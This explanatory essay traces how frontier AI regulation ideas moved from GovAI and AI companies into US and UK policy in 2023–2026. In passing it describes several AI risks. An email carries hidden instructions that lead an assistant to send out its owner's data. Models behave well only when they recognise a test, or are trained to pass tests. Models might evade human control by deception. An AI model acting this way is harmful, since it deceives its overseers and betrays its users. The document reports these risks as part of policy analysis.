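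In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Soon afterwards, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced people into federal offices as fast as possible. The federal government now also recruits technologists for limited terms through its own programme, Tech Force, and Trump has told the federal personnel office to assemble a reserve of outside AI experts. Both efforts serve the executive branch, while Congress still borrows technologists from outside organisations. TechCongress says it sent Congress 15 more in 2026, its sixteenth group.

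## Did the agenda for regulating frontier AI come from Oxford?

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to license advanced AI, but a law would first have to define which models it covered and what their developers had to do. In July 2023, 24 researchers published one of the first detailed proposals. They wanted developers to report on their work, test models for dangerous abilities and follow safety standards, and they thought governments might eventually have to license the riskiest models. Less than four months later, President Biden ordered developers to start reporting on their work.

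GovAI, a small institute that began at Oxford University, led the paper with staff at OpenAI. Several people who had worked on AI governance in Oxford had joined AI companies by then. So the agenda came partly from Oxford and partly from the companies, and some of its main ideas had other supporters before the paper appeared.

### A small group and its alumni

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. In 2017 he began a programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others studied risks to humanity's survival. The programme became GovAI in 2018, according to GovAI's own history. GovAI's annual report for that year listed five full-time researchers and two recently hired project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung.

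Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. He divided the questions into three groups: what AI might be able to do, how companies, governments and publics would compete over it, and which institutions should govern it. He concentrated on extreme risks, including lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, and AI systems whose aims conflict with human values. To show why preparation mattered, he asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expected to reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking and persuasion within 6 to 24 months, and to consider what advice anyone could give it.

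Regulation was a minor subject in 2018. Judging by the contents page, Dafoe's agenda has less than one page on public opinion and regulation, out of more than 50, and about two on standards, verification and enforcement. The agenda is more useful as evidence of who was in the network. In it, Dafoe thanked Helen Toner, later of CSET; Remco Zwetsloot, later of Horizon; Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

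In 2021 Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's place in the university depended on him, so the group became an independent nonprofit. Dafoe at first planned to help lead it from DeepMind, which was an obvious conflict of interest because GovAI studied how to regulate AI companies. By 2023 Ben Garfinkel was its director. Leung had moved to OpenAI, and later that year she joined the British government. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president.

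GovAI was still small when ChatGPT appeared. It had 12 seasonal fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, each of whom spent three months in Oxford on a research project, so the 2022 fellowships added up to about three years of work. It also hosted 13 research scholars on one-year posts between the start of 2023 and early 2024. Former fellows went to the British AI Safety Institute, RAND, DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Now Institute.

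A few fellows advanced quickly. Lennart Heim joined with little experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years was well known for his work on computing power.

Open Philanthropy was also GovAI's main funder. By July 2022 it had supplied about four fifths of the money listed on the EA Forum's page *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds about $170,000.

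### What the July paper proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Because the definition included models that could be dangerous, developers would have to take precautions before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model in use in July 2023 was dangerous enough to qualify, but that the next generation might be.

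Some of them preferred a different definition, covering any model that exceeded the general abilities of existing ones, so that regulators would not have to predict danger before deciding whether the rules applied.

They gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate:

- Unexpected capabilities. A model's average performance tends to improve steadily as developers use more computing power, but it may become good at a particular task quite suddenly. People also discover abilities after release. GPT-3 was many months old before researchers showed that models like it do much better on some problems when they reason step by step.
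- Deployment safety. Developers can't reliably prevent harm once a model is in use. People find prompts that get around its safeguards, and an attacker could hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send him its owner's data.
- Proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy costs far less. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it online without permission.

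Together, these problems are an argument against regulating only sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, because a criminal whom no regulator supervises could get a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed.

The claim about sudden abilities was already in dispute. Sceptics argued that the jumps come from how researchers score models. On their account, a maths test with no partial credit shows a leap where one with partial credit would show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues replied that a right answer is often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which kind of partial credit will predict right answers. This seems a fair reply as far as regulation is concerned, since a regulator needs to know beforehand when a model will be able to do something dangerous.

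The paper's remedy had three parts. Companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, perhaps with governments coordinating the work. Regulators would learn what developers were doing from compulsory reports, audits and whistleblowers, who would be protected. To make sure developers met the standards, governments would encourage voluntary certification, give a regulator the power to fine them, or require licences.

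Anderljung and colleagues also suggested what the first standards should contain. Developers should assess each model's risks, which includes testing it for dangerous capabilities and checking how well they can control it. Outside experts should examine it too. After release, developers should repeat a shorter assessment regularly, for example every three months. The results would determine how they could release the model:

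| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person | Monitor it closely and keep its weights from risky recipients |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Block the dangerous uses and check who the customers are |
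| Severe risk that safeguards can't contain | An assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased, guard it from theft and consider deleting it |

They were more cautious about licensing, which they thought was justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. A government could license the release of a model, as it does with new drugs, but it might also need to license development, because someone could steal a model before its release. They compared licensing development to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They also worried that regulators would lack expertise, and called TechCongress a promising step that was unlikely to be enough.

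### Who wrote it?

The table counts each author once. Those with several employers appear under GovAI or an AI company if they worked for one.

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 |
| GovAI | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere | 1 |
| Other think tanks and nonprofits | 5 |
| Universities | 4 |
| Akin Gump, a law firm | 2 |

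The five from OpenAI include Gillian Hadfield, who was also a professor in Toronto, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, who worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. In all, nine of the 24 authors had ties to an AI company, more than twice as many as had ties to GovAI.

The contribution notes make OpenAI's part look even larger. Of the three people who did writing and research as well as setting the paper's direction, two, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were at OpenAI. The third was Anderljung. But Leung had worked for GovAI, and O'Keefe had commented on Dafoe's agenda in 2018. The three had known one another's work for years, so it would be artificial to divide their ideas between OpenAI and Oxford. The authors also stated that neither they nor their employers necessarily agreed with every claim in the paper.

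### Tests, opinions and chips

Two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) had explained how developers might find dangerous capabilities. It proposed one set of tests for whether a model is able to cause extreme harm (for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) and another for whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities includes hacking, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

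They did not think tests would be enough. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits in tests but not on the road.

Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, among them Dafoe and the lead author, Toby Shevlane, who had also come from the Future of Humanity Institute. Two more worked at OpenAI, two at GovAI and one at Anthropic. Seven of the 21 also helped write the July paper. Leung had co-organised a workshop on dangerous capability tests in February 2023, the month before OpenAI released GPT-4. So this group was working on the subject before the open letters of that spring.

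GovAI also surveyed expert opinion. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to assess 50 practices for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across most mental tasks, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for the most popular ones, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and hiring outside auditors.

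This consensus is less impressive than it sounds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew, and 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies. Anderljung and colleagues then cited the survey repeatedly in support of the July paper's standards. Schuett and Anderljung worked on both the survey and the paper, so the paper relied to some extent on the opinions of their own circle.

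GovAI's third line of work was on computing power. Advanced chips are expensive physical goods, which makes them easier for a government to track than ideas or data. GovAI published a paper on requiring companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, and wrote in its annual report that the US government was exploring such measures. The report linked to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so GovAI helped develop this policy but didn't originate it.

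### Where did 10²⁶ come from?

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, with a threshold above that of "any model that has been trained to date". In a footnote, they introduced their best-known number, writing that 10²⁶ operations would be high enough, based on their reading of a chart from Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics. In an appendix, they gave the same figure as an example threshold and proposed exempting every model below it.

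OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was then about five times what the largest well-known model had used. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more for the computing alone.

Compute has advantages as a legal test. Developers plan how much they will use before training starts, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply. Anyone who can pay for enough compute to fall under the rules can probably also afford to comply.

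A fixed threshold goes out of date, though. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so models under the line become more capable every year. Computation also becomes cheaper. If its price halves, a developer can cross the line for $50 million, and the rules start to reach smaller firms. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as algorithms improve, but that would bring in smaller firms even sooner. They also noticed a loophole in which one developer could openly release a model just below the line and another could train it further.

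Matheny had given Congress the same number in June, before the paper came out. It is still unclear who thought of it, because Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a draft at a workshop, and their paper quotes Matheny's earlier call for licences.

As far as outsiders can tell, nobody released a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations while Biden's order, which adopted that threshold, was in force. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The first model to exceed the threshold was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Outside estimates put its training at several times 10²⁶ operations. Leading developers seldom publish such figures, so an earlier model may have exceeded the threshold unnoticed.

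### What governments took up

| Proposal in the July paper | What governments had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Safety standards | Biden told NIST to write testing guidelines, and Britain published a guide to company practices |
| Reports to regulators | Biden made them compulsory above the threshold |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Britain set up a team to run them, with companies' voluntary cooperation |
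| Penalties for unsafe developers | EU negotiators agreed on fines, but Britain and the United States had none |
| Licences | None |

Britain and the United States thus advanced furthest on the measures that, unlike licensing, needed no new law.

The wording of Biden's order is good evidence that its drafters knew the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert to design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyber attacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order leaves out disinformation and lists the other three in the same sequence. Its last example is the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a phrase its drafters are unlikely to have arrived at independently.

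This is a stronger link than the threshold, because anyone might have chosen a round number. It doesn't show who brought the wording to the White House. RAND, which sent drafts there, could have borrowed from the paper, as could an official who had read it. The drafters also departed from the paper on specialised models, such as those that predict how virulent a pathogen is. Anderljung and colleagues had left these to other laws, but the order gave biological models a lower threshold of their own.

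The drafters also went beyond the most popular practices in GovAI's survey. Respondents scored each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Testing for dangerous capabilities averaged 1.9, but registering large training runs with a government averaged only 1.1, and notifying a government before release averaged 0.9. Biden still made developers report their training plans.

The paper can't have prompted the White House to act, since Biden's staff were already preparing federal action in June. But it did reach people who advised legislators; according to GovAI, witnesses cited it in testimony to the Senate in July and later to the House. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cited it for an overview of possible requirements, alongside British guidance, the EU's AI Act and Biden's order.

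### How much of this began in Oxford?

Most of the individual ideas had other sources. Jeff Alstott of RAND was sending Congress a licensing plan in April, and Sam Altman urged senators to require licences in May. In a January 2022 poll cited in the July paper, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had called for testing before release, and Anderljung and colleagues credited AI ethics researchers with a long tradition of disclosing models' risks.

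Companies also supplied a good deal of the agenda. Schuett and colleagues took some of their 50 practices from what developers were already doing or planned to do. They expected companies to try things out first, best practices to emerge, standards bodies to write them down, and governments to turn the standards into law.

The Oxford group's main contribution was to combine these ideas, explain why the most capable models might need their own rules, and give officials definitions they could adapt. Its members could do this by July 2023 because some had been working on AI governance for five years. GovAI also lent staff to the British technology department, so its influence there did not depend on officials reading its papers.

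If GovAI had not existed, someone would very likely have proposed reporting rules and tests, since RAND and OpenAI were already moving in that direction. But Leung and Anderljung had learned the subject at GovAI, and Dafoe had built the group before he went to DeepMind. Without GovAI, the companies might have had fewer people who wanted outside scrutiny.

### Did the agenda favour large firms?

Deborah Raji's objection that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply also applies to the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that regulators who rely on industry for expertise may end up favouring industry. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. The exemption below 10²⁶ operations would also have spared universities and nearly all start-ups,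 because few could spend $100 million on training a model.

This is a good answer for most developers, but a weaker one for a company about to challenge the leaders. Such a company would have to pay the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor, while its rivals would already have safety teams, lawyers and a working relationship with the regulator. When only a handful of companies train the most capable models, one more competitor can make a considerable difference.

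The agenda also favoured companies that keep their models on their own servers. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be prudent not to release a potentially dangerous frontier model openly until someone had shown that this was safe. OpenAI and Google sold access to their best models and would have lost little under such a rule. Meta, which shared its models' weights, and the many small firms that build on open models would have lost more. None of the 24 authors worked for Meta. The charge that the agenda was biased against open developers, large and small, is therefore more convincing than the charge that it was biased against small firms in general.

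The survey only weakly supports the idea that companies wanted government protection from competitors. Company staff supported the 50 practices more strongly on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). They were less supportive than academics of notifying a government before release (0.5 against 1.5), though with so few respondents this difference could be due to chance. People who hoped to use regulation against their rivals would probably have been more eager to involve the government.

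After it left Oxford, GovAI's policy was to take no money from private companies. But its alumni often went to work for the companies it studied, so its younger researchers had some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

### The ideas in law since 2025

Trump ended the compulsory reports when he revoked Biden's order, but similar duties have since become law elsewhere. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American figure and low enough to include GPT-4.

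California came closer to the July paper's numbers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and keeps the threshold of 10²⁶. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their safety plans. Further training counts towards the threshold, which closes the loophole that Anderljung and colleagues had noticed. The legislators had other advice, including a report by academics that Newsom had convened, so they may not have taken any of this from the July paper.

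Neither California nor the EU requires a licence to train or release a frontier model.

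## Who staffed Britain's AI taskforce and safety summit?

Jade Leung helped write the July paper while she was at OpenAI, and by the end of October 2023 she was working for the British government. Her team there had not existed in March, when the government published its white paper on regulating AI. In the white paper, officials gave existential risk as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk that a new central team would monitor.

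Ministers planned to let existing regulators apply general principles, with no new legal duties at first. They wrote that supporting innovation meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk", and agreed with an official review that rushing to regulate could stifle the technology. Safety specialists did not object much. CLTR, a London think tank, said in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* that the white paper showed "real promise", and welcomed the idea that foundation models might need their own rules.

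Seven months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on the risks of the most capable models. Some officials worked on both the white paper and the summit. According to GovAI's *Alex Leonidou*, her team wrote the white paper and handled the policy side of the summit. Leonidou had been a lawyer for fifteen years before she joined the government, and she became a visiting fellow at GovAI only after she left government. New staff therefore can't fully explain the change, and ministers had presumably begun to want something different from their existing staff.

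### From March to November

- April. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Nitarshan Rajkumar joined the technology department, and on 24 April ministers announced £100 million for the taskforce.
- 30 May. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Sunak then said that he was "looking very carefully" at such risks.
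- 18 June. The government named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. By then Sunak had announced the summit. The same month, several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models.
- July. Staff of CLTR and GovAI, with researchers at AI companies and elsewhere, published their paper on regulating frontier AI. By August CLTR had presented it at 10 Downing Street.
- 7 September. Hogarth announced the Taskforce's new name, advisory board and first partners. That month the government also said the summit would deal only with frontier AI.
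- 26 October. Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Around the same time, the government published a paper on AI's risks that included previously classified information.
- 1–2 November. The summit took place at Bletchley Park.

Sunak took up existential risk and called the summit while the department still employed only one frontier AI researcher. Specialists outside government may have influenced him, directly or through the press. But most of the specialists who joined that summer arrived after he had decided, so they are more likely to have affected what the Taskforce and summit did than whether Sunak wanted a taskforce and a summit.

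### CLTR and the Cambridge centre

Two British organisations had already been trying to interest the government in extreme risks. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012. Its researchers study pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Former civil servants set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in 2020 to advise the government on the same kinds of risk.

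Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was CLTR's main funder and also supported the Cambridge centre. So these two groups, unlike CSET or GovAI, did not depend mainly on Open Philanthropy. Tallinn was himself an early investor in DeepMind and a former director of the company.

In June 2021 the two organisations and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021). The report argued that Britain should use the recovery from COVID to prepare for other extreme risks, much as it had founded the National Health Service after the Second World War. It listed actions for the next 12 months and said that tens of millions of pounds would achieve a good deal. The timing was sensible because a government spending review was approaching and ministers had just seen what a pandemic could cost.

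The report's specific influence on the government is hard to identify. In its National AI Strategy that September, the government acknowledged the long-term risk from general AI whose aims differ from ours, but the acknowledgement did not commit anyone to act. *Future Proof* may have contributed to it, but the government's own AI Council had also advised on the strategy.

The report's authors are easier to follow. Four of the eleven reappear in the events of 2023:

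- Jade Leung joined the Taskforce.
- Jess Whittlestone, by then CLTR's head of AI policy, advised the technology department.
- Markus Anderljung, a former specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office, was GovAI's head of policy.
- Haydn Belfield, at the Cambridge centre, answered critics who thought people like him had too much influence.

They had worked together two years before Sunak needed advice on AI, and each knew something about how the government handled risk. The report is therefore good evidence that an expert network existed before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ministers had been listening to it.

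### Where the Taskforce's people came from

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report is the best record of whom Hogarth recruited. The table sorts the people he named by their main work when they joined or began advising. It includes those added by 30 October, when the taskforce published its second report.

| Origin | People | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | Paul Christiano | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research |
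| Universities | Yoshua Bengio, Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Nitarshan Rajkumar | None |
| Companies and investors | Ian Hogarth, Matt Clifford, Jade Leung | Trail of Bits, Faculty, Advai, Gryphon Scientific |
| Security services and national security officials | Anne Keast-Butler, Matt Collins, Alex van Someren | None |
| Rest of the civil service | Ollie Ilott | None |
| Other nonprofits and professions | Rumman Chowdhury, Helen Stokes-Lampard | RAND, Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined |

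Safety organisations supplied only one of the 14 people, but four of the 11 partners. Three of the advisory board's seven members held national security posts. Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and van Someren was chief scientific adviser for national security. Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to represent people who might use AI in their work.

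Sorting people by employer understates how many of them worried about losing control of AI. Krueger, who helped plan the research before the summit, led a group at Cambridge that worked partly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and supervised Rajkumar's doctorate. Leung came from a company, but she had helped found GovAI and been its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Hogarth also recruited unnamed researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft.

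At least four of the taskforce's first six partners had received money from donors associated with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, which included ARC Evals. It had also funded RAND. The Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in technology, began with money from cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation.

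But Hogarth had practical reasons to choose these partners. He wanted outsiders to test models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", and few outsiders had ever tested one. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At RAND he named Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton, who were then testing whether chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. A chair with no interest in effective altruism would probably have chosen some of the same people, because the movement's donors had paid for much of this work when few others would.

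He also brought in people from outside that circle. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led work with the Taskforce at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. Chowdhury had led an ethics team at Twitter and organised a large public event where people tried to make chatbots misbehave.

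### What did 50 years of experience mean?

Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to more than 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October. Hogarth put it at 168 in his February 2024 report.

This shows that the team grew quickly, but it is a crude measure of what the team could do. A professor with 15 years of research experience adds as much to the total as five people with three years each, even if he works for the government only part-time. Gal, the Taskforce's first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

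The definition of frontier AI also seems to have been generous. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024. If the 168 years of experience were theirs, they averaged about seven years each, going back to about 2017, three years before GPT-3. Some of that experience must have been in older kinds of machine learning, though it was still useful to a department that had started with one such researcher.

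Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was his hardest problem, because the government could not match companies' pay. He and Rajkumar began hiring in July. After a trip to San Francisco that autumn, Hogarth thanked AI researchers he had never met for "telling their network to join and fighting for us in private".

That is unusually direct evidence that an expert network helped a government move faster, though Hogarth was writing partly to attract more applicants, so he had a reason to praise people who had already helped. The network he described included effective altruists but was wider than their movement. Someone posted the Taskforce's recruitment notice on the effective altruists' online forum, and their British newsletter reported Hogarth's appointment.

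### Hogarth, Clifford and Ilott

The three people with most responsibility for the Taskforce and summit had not come through a think tank or fellowship.

Hogarth was an investor who had put money into Anthropic, the London safety company Conjecture, the defence company Helsing, and Faculty, a British AI company that later became one of the Taskforce's partners. On his appointment he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or worked on their safety. As chair he reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary, while the department's top civil servant remained accountable for the Taskforce's money. His article in April had made him known as someone who took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, so Sunak must have known something of his views.

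His background probably helped in other ways. He called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government" and published progress reports modelled on start-ups' updates to investors. These reports gave researchers reason to believe they wouldn't have to wait months for a computer if they joined the civil service. Sunak and the companies had promised his team access to models, and 10 Downing Street's data science unit helped provide computing power.

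Matt Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, were Sunak's representatives for the summit. Clifford was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, so he could coordinate its work with the summit.

In June Clifford spoke at a conference of effective altruists in London and encouraged those who cared about AI safety to join the government or go on secondment. He said there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides", and warned that talk of the apocalypse seldom persuades policymakers. A government spokesperson later said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". His remarks fit that description well enough, since he saw what these people could offer the government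 but also how they might sound to a minister.

Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, had been head of Sunak's domestic private office. Hogarth compared Ilott's energy to that of General Groves, the army officer who ran the project to build the atomic bomb, and thanked Sunak for letting him go. Prime ministers do not usually give up such a senior aide for a minor project, so Ilott's move is some evidence that the Taskforce had strong political support. That support would have helped it gain access to people and institutions whoever its researchers were.

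### What the think tanks did for the government

The Prime Minister's special advisers on AI and two senior officials from the technology department attended CLTR's briefing on the July paper at 10 Downing Street, according to a memo CLTR wrote in August. The memo doesn't show that the briefing changed anyone's mind, and the officials may have invited CLTR because they were already interested in frontier models.

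In August CLTR wrote that Whittlestone was about to begin a one-day-a-week secondment to the department to help with AI policy before the summit, and that she was already advising several teams informally. After the summit, CLTR reported in *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* that she had taken up the secondment, now to advise on regulation. So she probably gave most of her pre-summit advice as an outsider. One person working one day a week does only a small part of a policy team's work, though officials who are new to a subject can learn a lot from a few hours with an expert.

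Just before the summit, officials published a 50-page guide to nine practices that frontier AI companies could adopt. CLTR says it helped with and reviewed parts of the guide, especially those on reporting about models, sharing information and managing risk within companies. This is CLTR's own account, but it is modest and specific, so it is easier to believe than a general claim to have shaped the summit.

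GovAI says in its *Annual Report 2023* that it wrote several memos for British policymakers and supplied the department with "implementation capacity through secondments", meaning that its staff helped to carry out policy. It also published suggestions for what the summit should achieve and spoke at the event.

Leung's move mattered more than any of these arrangements, because she stayed. Before joining the Taskforce in October, she led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI, including safety procedures for its next models. Few people had worked for both an AI developer and the government. She arrived too late to have much effect on the decisions to hold the summit and to concentrate on frontier models, but early enough to help decide what the institute would do after the summit.

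### The summit at Bletchley Park

Before the summit, the Taskforce and a separate summit team met ministers or senior officials from more than 30 countries. They also prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the first day on four subjects: misuse of AI, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Hogarth wanted delegates to argue about evidence instead of speculation. The Taskforce had been recruiting researchers for only about four months, so it could hardly have produced these demonstrations without partners who already knew how to run such tests.

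The governments represented, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They agreed to study AI's risks together and to commission an international report on the science, which Bengio chaired and the new institute supported. Several companies published their safety policies in answer to the British government's questions. Britain and the United States each promised a safety institute, and South Korea agreed to host the next summit.

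None of this was binding, which was partly why so much was possible in five months. CLTR thought the summit had made real progress, but wanted governments to start telling companies what safe development required, and to involve more of civil society in doing so. It also pointed out a weakness in the tests the new institutes would rely on. Testers mainly find the dangers they are looking for, so a model could pass and still have a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated.

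People who wanted a broader discussion held the AI Fringe, a series of events across Britain in the same week. Speakers discussed work, climate change, democracy and everyday uses of AI. Some claimed that technology companies had encouraged the government's narrow focus to control the conversation about regulation. CLTR's staff took part and reported more agreement than disagreement about AI's risks and how to respond to them, but CLTR had helped with the official summit and so was likely to see the two as complementary.

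### Did effective altruists capture British policy?

In September 2023, some researchers argued that effective altruists had gained too much influence over the government. Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, called the attention to existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from bias, privacy violations and other present harms. She thought the Taskforce listened mainly to industry, and that industry and effective altruism overlapped. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who worked on a publicly funded AI programme, worried that a narrow range of interests might take over the Taskforce's agenda.

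Some critics shared the concern about existential risk. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, said there had been a push to move people from existential risk organisations directly into policy jobs. He had told colleagues that he doubted secondments were a good idea, because they would lose the public's trust if they had deep connections to the bodies they hoped to regulate. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture went further, saying that effective altruists had become too close to AI companies and calling the result a "real regulatory capture story".

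The government denied that the movement had such influence. Its spokesperson said the Taskforce's work covered AI's benefits as well as its risks, and that ministers had heard a broad range of views on the white paper. Whittlestone said she too was concerned about companies dominating the discussion, and that she had argued for more independent experts at the summit.

Belfield, who considers himself an effective altruist, offered a different explanation. He said organisations like his had been petitioning the government for years, and he wasn't sure they had become any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. If the same people made much the same arguments in 2021 and 2023 but succeeded only the second time, something other than their skill must have changed. ChatGPT and the public alarm that followed are the obvious candidates.

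This explains the timing well, but it doesn't show who influenced the content. A government alarmed by ChatGPT could have concentrated on jobs or disinformation. It chose frontier models and catastrophic risks, which people in Belfield's network had studied and had proposals for. Years of apparently unsuccessful lobbying can also familiarize officials with a subject, so they know whom to call when a minister asks about it.

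"Capture" is still too strong a word. CLTR wanted the government to regulate AI companies, and GovAI's staff had proposed compulsory reporting and possibly licences. Britain relied on voluntary promises instead and passed no law on frontier AI. If these organisations had controlled the policy, they would surely have got more of what they asked for. They had more success with the Taskforce, where the government needed skills that they and their friends had.

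The charge that companies benefited is harder to dismiss, because voluntary testing suited them better than regulation. But in March, before most of the safety specialists arrived, ministers already preferred to avoid early legislation. Aitken's objection about whom the Taskforce consulted also has some merit, because nobody on the first advisory board except Stokes-Lampard had the job of speaking for ordinary people affected by AI.

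### From Taskforce to AI Security Institute

The group that had prepared the summit soon changed. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy, and that Chowdhury would not continue as a research director, partly to concentrate on other projects. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, became research directors. Summerfield took charge of research on AI's social effects. Irving's appointment seems to have especially pleased Hogarth, because a candidate had told him the previous July that he might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

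The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records that by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and that Leung, an AI governance researcher, was its chief technology officer. Ilott, a career civil servant, was still director that November. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that staff had evaluated 16 models and stresses that the institute never certified a model as safe. Governments learned from the tests what a model might be able to do, and ministers had to decide whether to act.

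The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa argues that this was a real change of policy. She points out that the institute dropped references to "societal impacts" and unequal outcomes from its public material, and she thinks it now studies only security. Her evidence about the language is good, and it supports those who feared in 2023 that fairness would be neglected. But the institute is still interested in whether people can control advanced AI, which is not a security problem in her sense of protecting systems from hostile outsiders.

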